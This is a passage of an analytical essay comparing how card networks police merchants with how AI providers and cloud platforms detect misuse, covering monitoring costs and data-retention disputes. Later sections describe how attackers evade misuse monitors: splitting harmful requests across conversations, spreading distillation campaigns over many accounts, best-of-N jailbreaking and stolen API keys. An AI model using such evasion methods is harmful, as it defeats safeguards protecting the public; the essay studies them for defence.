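Suppose that one merchant accounts for 50,000 of the payments and 3,000 of the reports and disputes. If the acquirer dropped that merchant, it would lose 2.5% of its transactions, but its ratio would fall to 8,500 ÷ 1,950,000, or 0.436%, and it would owe no fee.

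If the acquirer instead kept the bad merchant and signed up safer ones to dilute the ratio, it would still owe fees. It would need more than 300,000 extra payments without a complaint to get below 0.5%. Visa would then apply the merchant threshold, because it does so when the acquirer's own ratio is acceptable, and this merchant's ratio is 6%. The 3,000 reports and disputes would cost $24,000. In *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, the payment company TabaPay warns its clients that the acquirer may recover such fees from the merchants that caused them.

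Mastercard plans similar limits for acquirers from April 2027, but with fines that depend on how long the problem lasts. According to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*, an acquirer with a rate between 0.5% and 0.7% will pay nothing for 11 months, then $25,000 a month, and $50,000 a month from the nineteenth month. At 0.7% or more, fines start in the third month and eventually reach $100,000 a month, and Mastercard may suspend or end the acquirer's licence. The count restarts only after three consecutive months of compliance. The acquirer in the example would have almost a year to fix the problem before Mastercard fined it, while Visa could charge it from the second breach.

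Both networks' ratios miss misconduct that nobody complains about. Someone who orders prescription drugs from an illegal pharmacy and receives them has no reason to complain. A dishonest merchant can also keep its ratio down by refunding the customers who do complain. McCoy and colleagues cite research on sellers of fake antivirus software who managed refunds to keep their chargebacks below the level that would attract attention, and Visa's ratio leaves out disputes that merchants settle through certain early-resolution services.

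### Website checks, fines and a discount for monitoring

Networks therefore also look at what merchants sell. Mastercard's Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM) programme covers transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's opinion, may damage its brand. Cases can start with a tip from the police, a trademark owner or a cardholder, or with Mastercard's own checks.

Mastercard notifies the acquirer, which has two business days to report back if the case came from a government body and usually five otherwise. The acquirer must provide the merchant's application and contract, monthly sales figures, the result of its MATCH search and a plan to fix the problem. If the seller is a sponsored merchant, the acquirer must get the equivalent records from the payment facilitator.

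The fine can be $200,000 for each merchant involved. An acquirer that can prove the violation began less than 80 days before the notice may pay $2,500 a day instead, so a violation ten days old would cost $25,000. Acquirers can therefore save a lot of money by keeping records that show when a violation started.

Mastercard may reduce the fine further. If the acquirer or its monitoring firm found the violation and stopped it before Mastercard noticed, the reduction can be 100%. If Mastercard found it first and the acquirer stopped it within two business days, the reduction is 75% for an acquirer that uses a registered monitoring firm and follows all the programme's rules, which brings a $200,000 fine down to $50,000. An acquirer without such a firm gets a 25% reduction and pays $150,000. An acquirer that lets the violation continue gets no reduction.

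The basic fine works much like strict liability, but the discount rewards care. An acquirer that looks for violations and stops those it finds can expect to pay less than one that doesn't look. By contrast, the early internet cases that Spier and Van Loo criticise gave platforms a reason not to look.

However, the acquirer chooses and pays the monitoring firm, so the firm has a reason to please its client, just as an auditor does. Mastercard limits this by approving the firms and requiring their monthly reports unaltered. The firm must watch each merchant's site continuously, including members-only pages, and report possible violations to the acquirer within five business days. The acquirer then has 15 days to investigate and stop them. If Mastercard finds something the firm missed, the firm must explain why. G2 Risk Solutions' *MMP Requirements 2026*, a sales page for such monitoring, adds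 that merchants who joined from January 2026 need a scan before their first transaction.

The merchant often ends up paying the fine. A provider can take the money from the merchant's reserve, and McCoy and colleagues note that a merchant facing a complaint of criminal activity can lose the whole reserve.

### The shared list of terminated merchants

Mastercard's MATCH file is meant to make it harder for a merchant that loses its account to open one at another bank. When an acquirer terminates a merchant for one of the reasons in Mastercard's rules, it has to add the merchant to the file with a code for the reason, such as 24 for illegal transactions. A listing normally lasts five years. Mastercard can also add merchants itself. If it suspects coercion, it may use a provisional code while it investigates, then delete the entry if it can't confirm the coercion.

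The screening rules require acquirers to search the file but don't tell them to refuse everyone in it. In practice a listing is a serious obstacle, because if Mastercard later opens a BRAM case, the acquirer has to produce the search result it saw before signing the merchant and would have to explain why it ignored a warning. The file is therefore far more powerful than a single bank's decision, and a wrong entry does more harm. The acquirer that makes the entry is a private company protecting itself from fines, and it has little to gain from giving a former customer the benefit of the doubt.

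### Evidence that pressure on banks works

The best evidence comes from two studies of online shops that advertised through spam. In the first, *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the resource that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, grouped the sites by the organisation behind them and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and software. For 76 purchases, they obtained data showing which bank had received the money.

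Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That percentage measures spam volume, not sales. It also assumes that each organisation used the same bank for all its sites, an assumption the test purchases largely supported.

Sellers could easily replace other parts of the business. A web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who would provide one in less than five days. The researchers kept buying from sellers for four more months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one new bank appeared. These results show that payment was a bottleneck, but nobody had yet tried to cut sellers off from it on a large scale.

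In 2011, trademark owners began complaining to the card networks about sites selling counterfeits. Visa had just tightened its rules on high-risk merchants, and the networks had agreed to act on evidence from brand owners. A brand owner bought counterfeit goods from a site and reported the sale to the network, which identified the site's acquiring bank and demanded that it fix the problem. McCoy and colleagues followed 25 organisations selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software for over two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained data on about 170 complaints.

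In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked what happened to the seller's next purchase. The percentages here come from their counts.

| Seller's next purchase after an account went out of use | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
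| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Sellers with complaints were clearly more likely to change banks, but they were about as likely as those without to stop taking payments. The two markets differed. Among software sellers, no later purchase succeeded for 6 of 16 accounts with complaints (38%), compared with 8 of 44 without (18%). Among medicine sellers, the figures were 4 of 32 (13%) and 26 of 141 (18%), so there is no sign that complaints made them stop taking payments.

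The numbers are small, they cover only Visa, and the brand owners didn't choose their targets at random. Some sellers also learned to recognise undercover buyers, so a refused order didn't always mean the seller had lost its bank.

Other evidence supports the difference between the software and medicine markets. One large software company had complained about every organisation selling counterfeit software and about each new account they opened. Sellers told their partners that they were closing, and one wrote on a Russian-language forum that all such programmes had closed. In fact, two survived by removing that company's products and still selling other companies' software. The campaign against medicine sellers was less thorough, and their market was larger and more profitable.

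Even sellers who found another bank could lose reserves of over $1 million when an account closed. To keep out undercover buyers, some required customers to send a photo of their identity document, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Payment pressure reliably closed accounts and made the business more expensive, but it shut down a market only when a complainant kept pursuing every replacement account.

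### Merchants hidden behind other merchants

Sellers also responded to stricter rules by disguising what they sold, which made the category codes less informative. In 2010, close to 90% of the medicine purchases that McCoy and colleagues made carried the correct code. After Visa named those codes as high-risk, sellers and their processors began to label pharmacies as grocery stores or cosmetics shops. Nearly half of the purchases in the study's last eight months had the wrong code, and close to 70% did in the last two months.

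In transaction laundering, a merchant that can't get an account sends its sales through another merchant's account. The researchers found a seller of counterfeit software taking payments through a car rental agency in Spain, and other sellers using an online wallet company. A dishonest sales organisation can also register a series of shell companies with different banks and sell access to their accounts. Each bank sees a plausible small business, and no single account has to carry enough sales to look suspicious.

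Some processors helped fraudulent merchants. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with the processor Allied Wallet, which it had accused of creating fake foreign companies and sending banks dummy websites so that fraudulent merchants could get accounts. In 2020 First Data, one of the largest US processors, agreed to pay $40.2 million over charges that it had ignored repeated warnings about a sales agent who was laundering payments for scams. Both companies were supposed to be checking merchants. Network fines had not been enough to stop the problem, and a public agency with legal powers of investigation had to step in.

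Large payment facilitators create a milder version of the same problem, since one bad sponsored merchant can go unnoticed among thousands of good ones. According to ChargebackHelp, Mastercard will respond from April 2027 by applying its chargeback limits to each sponsored merchant that the transaction data identify. This won't catch a merchant that spreads its sales across several accounts to keep each below the limit.

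### Lawful trade cut off

An acquirer loses much less by refusing an honest merchant than by keeping a dishonest one. Suppose it earns 0.5% of the sales of a merchant that sells $2 million a year, which is $10,000. A 5% chance of a $200,000 BRAM fine would cancel that out, so the acquirer would have no financial reason to keep the account, even though the merchant is 95% likely to be doing nothing wrong. Mastercard's rule is also broad, which makes this worse because a bank can't easily predict what will damage Mastercard's brand.

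Governments can also pressure banks to police merchants. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department investigated banks and processors that served merchants it suspected of fraud. Critics in Congress and the affected industries said banks had responded by dropping lawful businesses, including payday lenders and gun dealers. The department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

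A dispute over video games in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to find out who made such a decision. After the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to act against games depicting sexual violence, Valve removed some adult games from its Steam store. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many that nobody had complained about. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues that payment companies have long discriminated against sexual content, but accepts that some of the material they recently pushed out was used to cause harm.

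Mastercard replied on 1 August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve answered that Mastercard had dealt with processors and acquiring banks, which had then passed the message to Valve and cited Mastercard's rule on illegal or brand-damaging transactions. Both accounts can be true, because banks that the network fines for brand damage will work out for themselves what to avoid, without the network instructing the store. The store then has nobody to appeal to, since the bank can point to the network's rule and the network can say it never made a decision about the store.

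In its public documents, Visa also presents its controls as a matter of law. It says the Integrity Risk Program is meant to keep illegal activity out of its system, especially from higher-risk types of business. That doesn't fully answer the critics, because a lawful merchant in one of those trades still faces extra checks and costs, and its bank may decide the account isn't worth the trouble.

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It told federal bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious views or their lawful business activities. The order didn't change the card networks' contracts. Mastercard can still fine a US bank for keeping a merchant that damages the Mastercard brand, but the bank's regulator can now criticize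 it for dropping a lawful merchant.

### Civitai

Payment companies have already forced an AI company to change its rules. Civitai is a large site where people share image-generating models. At the time, many of these models were designed to reproduce the appearance of real people, and some users had made pornography of people who had not consented. Civitai depended on card payments because it sold memberships and an on-site currency that users spent on generating images.

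Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment processor. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned content depicting incest, self-harm, certain fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, and stopped creators from earning money from the likenesses of real people. The processor still cut the site off, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

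Civitai then banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both pressure from payment processors and new AI laws in the United States and Europe, so the ban can't be attributed to payment pressure alone. 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. Soon afterwards, a competitor, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

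The payment processor acted as a gatekeeper even though it had no part in building or running the models. Civitai changed its behaviour quickly because the processor had more bargaining power. But the resulting rules covered depictions of guns and hypnosis as well as material that had real victims.

The ban also came too late to contain the models. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing their work, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. Closing a shop's card account stops it from taking further card payments, but doesn't delete models that people have already downloaded.

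## Who can see misuse, and at what cost

Card networks learn about many bad merchants from cheated customers, who dispute the payment with their bank. Someone who loses money to a fake delivery notice written with an AI model has paid nothing to AWS or Anthropic that they could dispute. AI companies therefore have to find most misuse themselves, and the records they need are spread across the companies in the supply chain.

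### What each company can observe

The table covers an app built on a model that a cloud platform sells, sometimes through a reseller. It shows what each company could learn if it looked, though contracts often limit how much they may inspect.

| | Model developer | Cloud platform | Reseller | App developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and answers | Only where it runs the model itself, as Anthropic does in Foundry | Yes, for models it hosts | Yes, if traffic passes through its servers | Yes, for its own app |
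| End user's identity | No | No, only the account holder's | Only if the end user is its customer | Often, from a login or an order |
| Payment details | Direct customers' | Account holders' | Its customers' | Its users', if they pay |
| App's purpose | What the customer declares | What the customer declares, and the app's standing instructions | Little | Yes |
| One user's history across sessions | Seldom | Only if the app labels each user's requests | Only for its own customers | Yes, if it keeps logs |
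| Activity across accounts | Among direct customers | Across its own platform | Among its customers | Among its own users |
| Activity across clouds | Only if the clouds report to it | No | For its own traffic, if it buys from several | For its own traffic, if it buys from several |
| Real-world effects | From tips and investigations | From complaints and, with AI agents, from the traffic | Seldom | From its users' complaints |

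Privacy promises explain only some of the gaps. AWS can't tell whether two requests from the parcel company came from the same customer unless the company labels them. The parcel company can tell, but it won't know if a customer it blocked last week tries the same misuse in a pharmacy's app.

Pooling the records would be difficult because AWS files its records under an account number, Google under a different one, and the parcel company under a customer's email address. To match them, the companies would have to share identifying details about people who are nearly all innocent.

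Account details can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The name and payment details on the account belonged to the company whose key was stolen. That company had the best chance of noticing the misuse, because it could recognise requests that its staff and software hadn't made.

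### Signals in a single request

Research on monitoring AI services for misuse began before chatbots were in wide use. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) studied cloud services for tasks such as face recognition. They noted that providers already counted every request to bill for it, and proposed searching those records for "misuse indicators", patterns that would justify a closer look. For example, a very high rate of face-recognition requests could mean a customer was running mass surveillance. A provider could see that rate from metadata, such as the time and size of each request, without looking at the images.

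Javadi and colleagues expected these indicators to suggest misuse, not prove it. They also recognized that providers might hold back because customers might object to monitoring and because it might expose the provider to more liability. US privacy law generally leaves companies enough room to monitor their own services, according to LawAI, a research institute. The following year, in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues set out the design choices. A provider can read content or only metadata, study one customer or compare many, and keep its records briefly or permanently.

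A single fake delivery notice is hard to identify from metadata, so detection now usually starts with a classifier, a model that scores each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use. Classifiers work immediately and need no stored history, but they can't settle cases that depend on permission, such as network tests. The essay *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* points out that code that checks a firewall for mistakes is the same whoever owns the firewall.

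Test scores can make classifiers look better than they are. Many test sets contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision (the share of flags that are correct) on such a set is a poor predictor of how many wrong flags moderators will see when harm is rare.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common misuse is. If half of all requests are misuse, a detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will be right in 99.9% of its flags. That share falls to about 90% if 1 request in 100 is misuse, and to less than 1% if 1 in 100,000 is.

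### Patterns across conversations

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

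In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder misuse is to detect when a harmful request is split into innocent-looking parts. They wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models can't answer, then split them up in this way. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

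Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the separate parts. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and had a model read them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised a larger general-purpose model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still rose sharply when attackers hid their requests among many harmless ones.

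*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) first tested whether splitting a task across conversations gets more help from models. It tried two tasks, building a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, on nine models. Attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 18.7% of attempts when they asked for everything in one prompt, and in 37.4% when they used separate conversations. The effect varied, and a few models gave little or no extra help.

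Their detector, also called Magnet, records what users have obtained and ignores what they say they want. Experts list the components of each attack, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. A model checks the answers in each conversation against the list, and Magnet adds any new component to the user's tally. It flags the user once the tally includes a set share of the components of one attack. The researchers compared Magnet with two other methods on 336 test cases.

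| Method | What it examines | Precision | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | Each conversation separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compressed history | The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | Components obtained in all conversations | about 95% | 75.0% |

Magnet's precision here is calculated from its published overall score. Looking across conversations clearly helped, since the per-conversation method missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet did only slightly better than the compressed history, but it held up better when the researchers flooded the history with repeated messages.

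Magnet's precision would be much lower on a real service. If its test cases were evenly split between harmful and harmless users, it wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 1 user in 10,000 were assembling an attack, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. It also finds only attacks that experts have already broken down into components.

All methods of this kind need a record of what the user did earlier. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists misuse that shows up only across many requests, including repeated attempts to get round a refusal, espionage, and extortion campaigns. OpenAI accepts this point in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which explains that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) judge each interaction separately. The two companies have disagreed about who should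 hold the record. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 30-day storage rule with OpenAI's plan to leave content under the customer's control.

A company using Magnet could keep only the tally of components as its record and delete the conversations, which would be much less intrusive. But a reviewer would then have nothing to read when a flag came up, and the company couldn't recheck old conversations for a newly discovered kind of attack.

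### Links between accounts

A user's history is of limited use if the user has several accounts. Isak and Dressman tracked single user IDs and left linking accounts to future work, suggesting payment cards, devices and internet addresses as possible ways to do it.

If those links fail, a provider may have to rely on the requests alone. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to detect distillation campaigns this way. Khilar added simulated campaigns to a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none of which sent more requests than an ordinary user. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together more than ordinary groups' topics had in past weeks.

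The monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version, when tested on 17 weeks of data not used to design it. It raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign, or roughly one a year. In earlier tests, methods that examined accounts one by one caught almost nothing. When the campaigns mixed in ordinary requests, the best version caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks.

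These results came from small populations, in which the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both worked and kept false alarms low. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%.

Ordinary users also send similar requests at the same time, as when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. A customer testing the model from ten accounts set off the alarm about as often as a real campaign did. If a campaign relays requests from real users, the text may be indistinguishable from ordinary use.

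The method did much better when Khilar gave it 30% of a campaign's accounts to start from. It then recovered 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although the test used thresholds chosen in hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. A payment record that exposes some accounts can therefore lead to the rest, if the same company can also analyse the text. A cloud platform holds both the payment records and the text for the models it hosts, but a campaign split evenly between two clouds would look half as large to each.

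Imperfect monitoring can still reduce what abusers gain. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected one. That figure comes from one small model and one set of maths problems, so it may not hold for large-scale distillation.

### Complaints and investigations

Other leads come from outside the traffic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reports that it used automated safeguards and human investigations to find 832 accounts, which it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

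Human investigators can connect an account to evidence that no classifier receives, such as a security firm's report of a new phishing campaign. Their work is slow and usually starts after some harm has happened. App developers may hear earlier about harm to their own users, who know which app they were using, but someone who receives a fake delivery notice doesn't know which app was used to write it.

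AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, make some effects of misuse easier to see. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Anthropic's models to run commands on victims' systems, and the company's investigators identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The results of such commands return to the model as text, so a company that can read the traffic can follow the attack as it happens. When someone copies a phishing message out of an app, the company has no comparable record of what happens next.

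### A cost example

More accurate detection can cost more. In a hypothetical example, apps on one cloud platform send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse. A central detector run by the platform catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. App developers, who know what their apps are for, also catch 90% but wrongly flag only 0.02%. A person reviews each flag at a cost of $2. The central detector costs $5 million a year to run, while 5,000 app developers would each spend $20,000 a year on their own detectors, or $100 million in total.

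| | Central system | 5,000 app developers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught per day | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Total flags per day | about 10,090 | about 2,090 |
| Reviews per year | $7.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Detection per year | $5 million | $100 million |
| Total per year | $12.4 million | $101.5 million |
| Cost per misuse request caught | about $380 | about $3,100 |

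Using the developers' knowledge saves about $5.8 million a year in reviews but adds $95 million in detection costs, because 5,000 companies each pay for detection that the platform could build once. Developers would be cheaper only if detection cost each of them less than about $2,170 a year, or if a review cost more than about $32. Reviewing whether a customer had permission to test a network could easily cost more than $32, but a platform wouldn't need a specialist to look at every flag.

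Reviewing flags with an AI model could reduce the platform's largest expense. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this for attacks on a very large technology provider's own systems. A language model removed false alarms effectively, but it also dismissed a third of the real attacks it saw, and cover stories could mislead it. At that rate, the platform in the example would catch 60 cases a day instead of 90. The study recommends using language models only at the end of the process, with fixed rules limiting what they can decide. It also judges detectors by how many attacks they find with no more than 10 false alarms a day, whereas the central detector in the example produces 10,000.

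A cheaper option is for app developers to tell the platform what their apps do. The parcel company could declare that its assistant answers questions about deliveries and never writes messages to strangers. If such declarations cut the central system's false alarm rate to 0.02%, they would be worthwhile at a cost of up to about $1,170 per developer per year. Honest developers would have a reason to cooperate, since fewer false alarms mean fewer interruptions. Others would lie, as illegal pharmacies did when they posed as grocery stores to card networks, so the platform would still have to check what each app does against what its developer declared.

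### When abusers move and some developers don't look

The example assumes that every app developer looks for misuse. Suppose 20% of them don't, and that misuse is spread evenly across the apps. The other developers would catch 72 misuse requests a day instead of 90. If half of the misuse in their apps then moved to the unwatched ones, they would catch only 36 a day but still spend $80 million a year. The central system would catch 90 a day in both cases, because abusers who switch apps stay on the platform.

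Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that where it is easy to enter a market, rules that bind only established companies may simply shift activity to less scrupulous providers. A strict cloud platform might then report a fall in misuse when the misusers had only moved to a lax reseller. The platform couldn't tell this apart from a real fall using its own records, so counts of banned accounts are weak evidence that enforcement works.

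The central system also loses some of its advantage when misuse is visible only in context. Suppose that 30 of the 100 misuse requests look normal to anyone who doesn't know the app, like a delivery notice from a parcel company's account. The central detector would catch 63 requests, or 90% of the other 70. If all the app developers checked for misuse, they would still catch 90, but each of the extra 27 caught per day would cost about $9,000. That would be worth paying to prevent a serious cyberattack, but probably not to stop a typical attempt at a homework scam.

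Asking for detection only where context matters most would be cheaper. If 250 app developers accounted for 20 of the 30 hidden requests, their detection would cost $5 million a year and catch 18 more requests a day, at about $760 each, excluding the cost of reviews. But the platform would first have to identify those 250 developers, and a risky app may not look risky when its developer opens an account.

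### Is there a single least-cost avoider?

In the basic example, one central system catches as much misuse as 5,000 developers at about an eighth of the cost. That holds only if the text reveals the misuse, all the abusers stay on one platform, and the platform can keep enough history to recognise an attack spread over time. Otherwise, which company can catch misuse most cheaply depends on the task.

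Curl and Rozenshtein call the choice of least-cost avoider "contested" in practice. In their example, a model's developer, the company deploying the model, the platform distributing its output and the user could each have stopped false medical advice at some cost. For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the principle may point to the end user, who often can't pay damages. They also observe that companies further from the end user are better placed to deal with harms that don't depend on context, while closer companies can be more precise but may lack the resources or incentives to enforce rules.

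The evidence on detection supports that division. Cloud platforms can screen every request and look for linked accounts most cheaply, because they can spread the cost over many customers and hold both payment records and text. App developers should identify users, provide context and judge ambiguous flags. They could also label each user's requests with a code that hides the person's name. The platform could then follow a pattern across conversations and ask the developer to block one user instead of suspending the whole app. Only the model developer deals with every cloud that sells its model, so it is best placed to compare warnings from different clouds, provided the clouds send them.

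Companies can also share the work of detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business customer can store the records in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns, and the customer's staff, who have context that Anthropic lacks, review the flags. This works well for a stolen key or a rogue employee, but poorly if the customer is the abuser, because the customer receives the warning. Under the system that OpenAI previewed, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

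The law could still hold one company responsible for the whole process, even if others do parts of it more cheaply. Mastercard holds acquirers responsible for their merchants but lets them hire firms to monitor those merchants. Similarly, a cloud platform could run the central screening and require app developers, as a condition of service, to label their users and answer its questions. Few app developers could take on the platform's role, because they can't see other companies' apps and have little power over the platforms they depend on.

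## What cloud platforms monitor, store and share

A cloud platform can search for misuse only in text that its contracts let it read, and it can recognise an attack spread over several days only if it keeps records. Many business customers have arranged zero data retention (ZDR), under which nobody stores their prompts and outputs once the model has answered. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped selling its most capable models with ZDR. The dispute that followed changed which company stores customers' conversations, whose staff may read the suspicious ones and who is warned about them.

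### From a flagged prompt to a suspension on Azure

Microsoft has published a detailed account of what happens between a suspicious prompt and a suspension. In July 2025, Microsoft described these steps for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it runs and sells OpenAI's models:

1. Classifiers look for harmful text and images in prompts and outputs, and grade how severe they are.
2. Software scores the customer's behaviour over time. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules).
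3. A language model may check a sample of the flagged material. The monitoring system doesn't store what this model reads.
4. If the automated check isn't confident enough, or isn't available, a Microsoft employee may read the material. The employee needs a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and works in the European Economic Area if the customer's service runs there.
5. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who don't fix it, or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

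Microsoft carries out all five steps, and OpenAI has no role in them. The score applies to the customer, so one person who keeps trying to jailbreak the parcel company's delivery assistant raises the whole company's score.

Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review through "modified abuse monitoring", but they have to apply and meet extra eligibility criteria. The option is meant for businesses that handle highly sensitive or confidential data, or that don't want or have no right to let Microsoft store and read their prompts. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Human reviewers would have seen the cases that are hardest for the software to judge, so without them these customers are more likely to be wrongly accused, and Microsoft is more likely to miss real abuse among them.

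OpenAI also offers a control called modified abuse monitoring to customers who buy from it directly. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and answers. Approved customers can use either modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR) to keep their content out of the logs. ZDR also stops some features from saving conversations for the customer's own later use.

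Rules about where data is stored can also weaken monitoring. For example, a customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan must first get approval for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI then has less evidence of misuse, even if the customer cares only about the storage location.

### Bedrock before Fable 5

AWS promised more privacy than Microsoft did. In April 2026, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review. Classifiers labeled prompts and answers with a type of harm and a confidence level. AWS looked for repeated violations in those labels and didn't store the prompts or answers.

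AWS could share anonymised classifier results with model developers, but not prompts or outputs. Anthropic might therefore have learned that phishing flags on Claude were rising, without learning which customers were responsible or what they had asked for.

AWS made an exception to this hands-off approach for images of child sexual abuse. If it detected one in a customer's input, it would block the request and could report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports.

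The weakness of the April system was that AWS had no old conversations to recheck when researchers discovered a new kind of attack.

### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic classed both as Covered Models, its term for models whose abilities call for additional precautions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires every platform that offers such a model to keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default.

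InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that, at launch, Bedrock customers could use the models only if they turned on a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would store this data for 30 days, and its staff could review it. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up the main reason to use Bedrock, its role as a neutral party between customers and model developers. Without that, Farris wrote, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

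The change also created legal work for customers, who had to add Anthropic to their lists of companies that process personal data, amend contracts and reconsider whether they had a lawful basis for each use. One person who worked with health data asked on Reddit whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a supplier handles patient records. That person's employer used Bedrock because AWS had signed one.

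Farris also worried that the US government could demand the stored data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. European customers already faced some of this risk because AWS is also American. The new rule added to it by creating a 30-day store of text, since the government can't demand text that no company has kept.

Other complaints were about the launch. AWS gave security teams no warning. A single command could turn on data sharing for a whole AWS account, and existing alarms could miss the change because it was logged in a different category from most Bedrock activity. AWS had a control that let an organisation forbid the setting everywhere, but Farris found that the instructions weren't available when the launch was announced. AWS later advised customers to keep Fable 5 in projects separate from their other work.

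AWS and Anthropic gave customers different accounts of where their data was. AWS said their data left AWS, while Anthropic said that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS". Farris suggested that both could be true if the text was stored in AWS and Anthropic's software and reviewers read it there.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the cost

Anthropic defended the rule by pointing to attacks that can be detected only across many requests. One is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewrites a refused prompt, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon, until the model answers. Each refused request looks ordinary on its own.

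To reassure customers, Anthropic limited who could read the stored text. Its staff can't open conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic also promised never to train models on business customers' data without permission. That promise addresses a common fear, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital may let another company see patient records at all.

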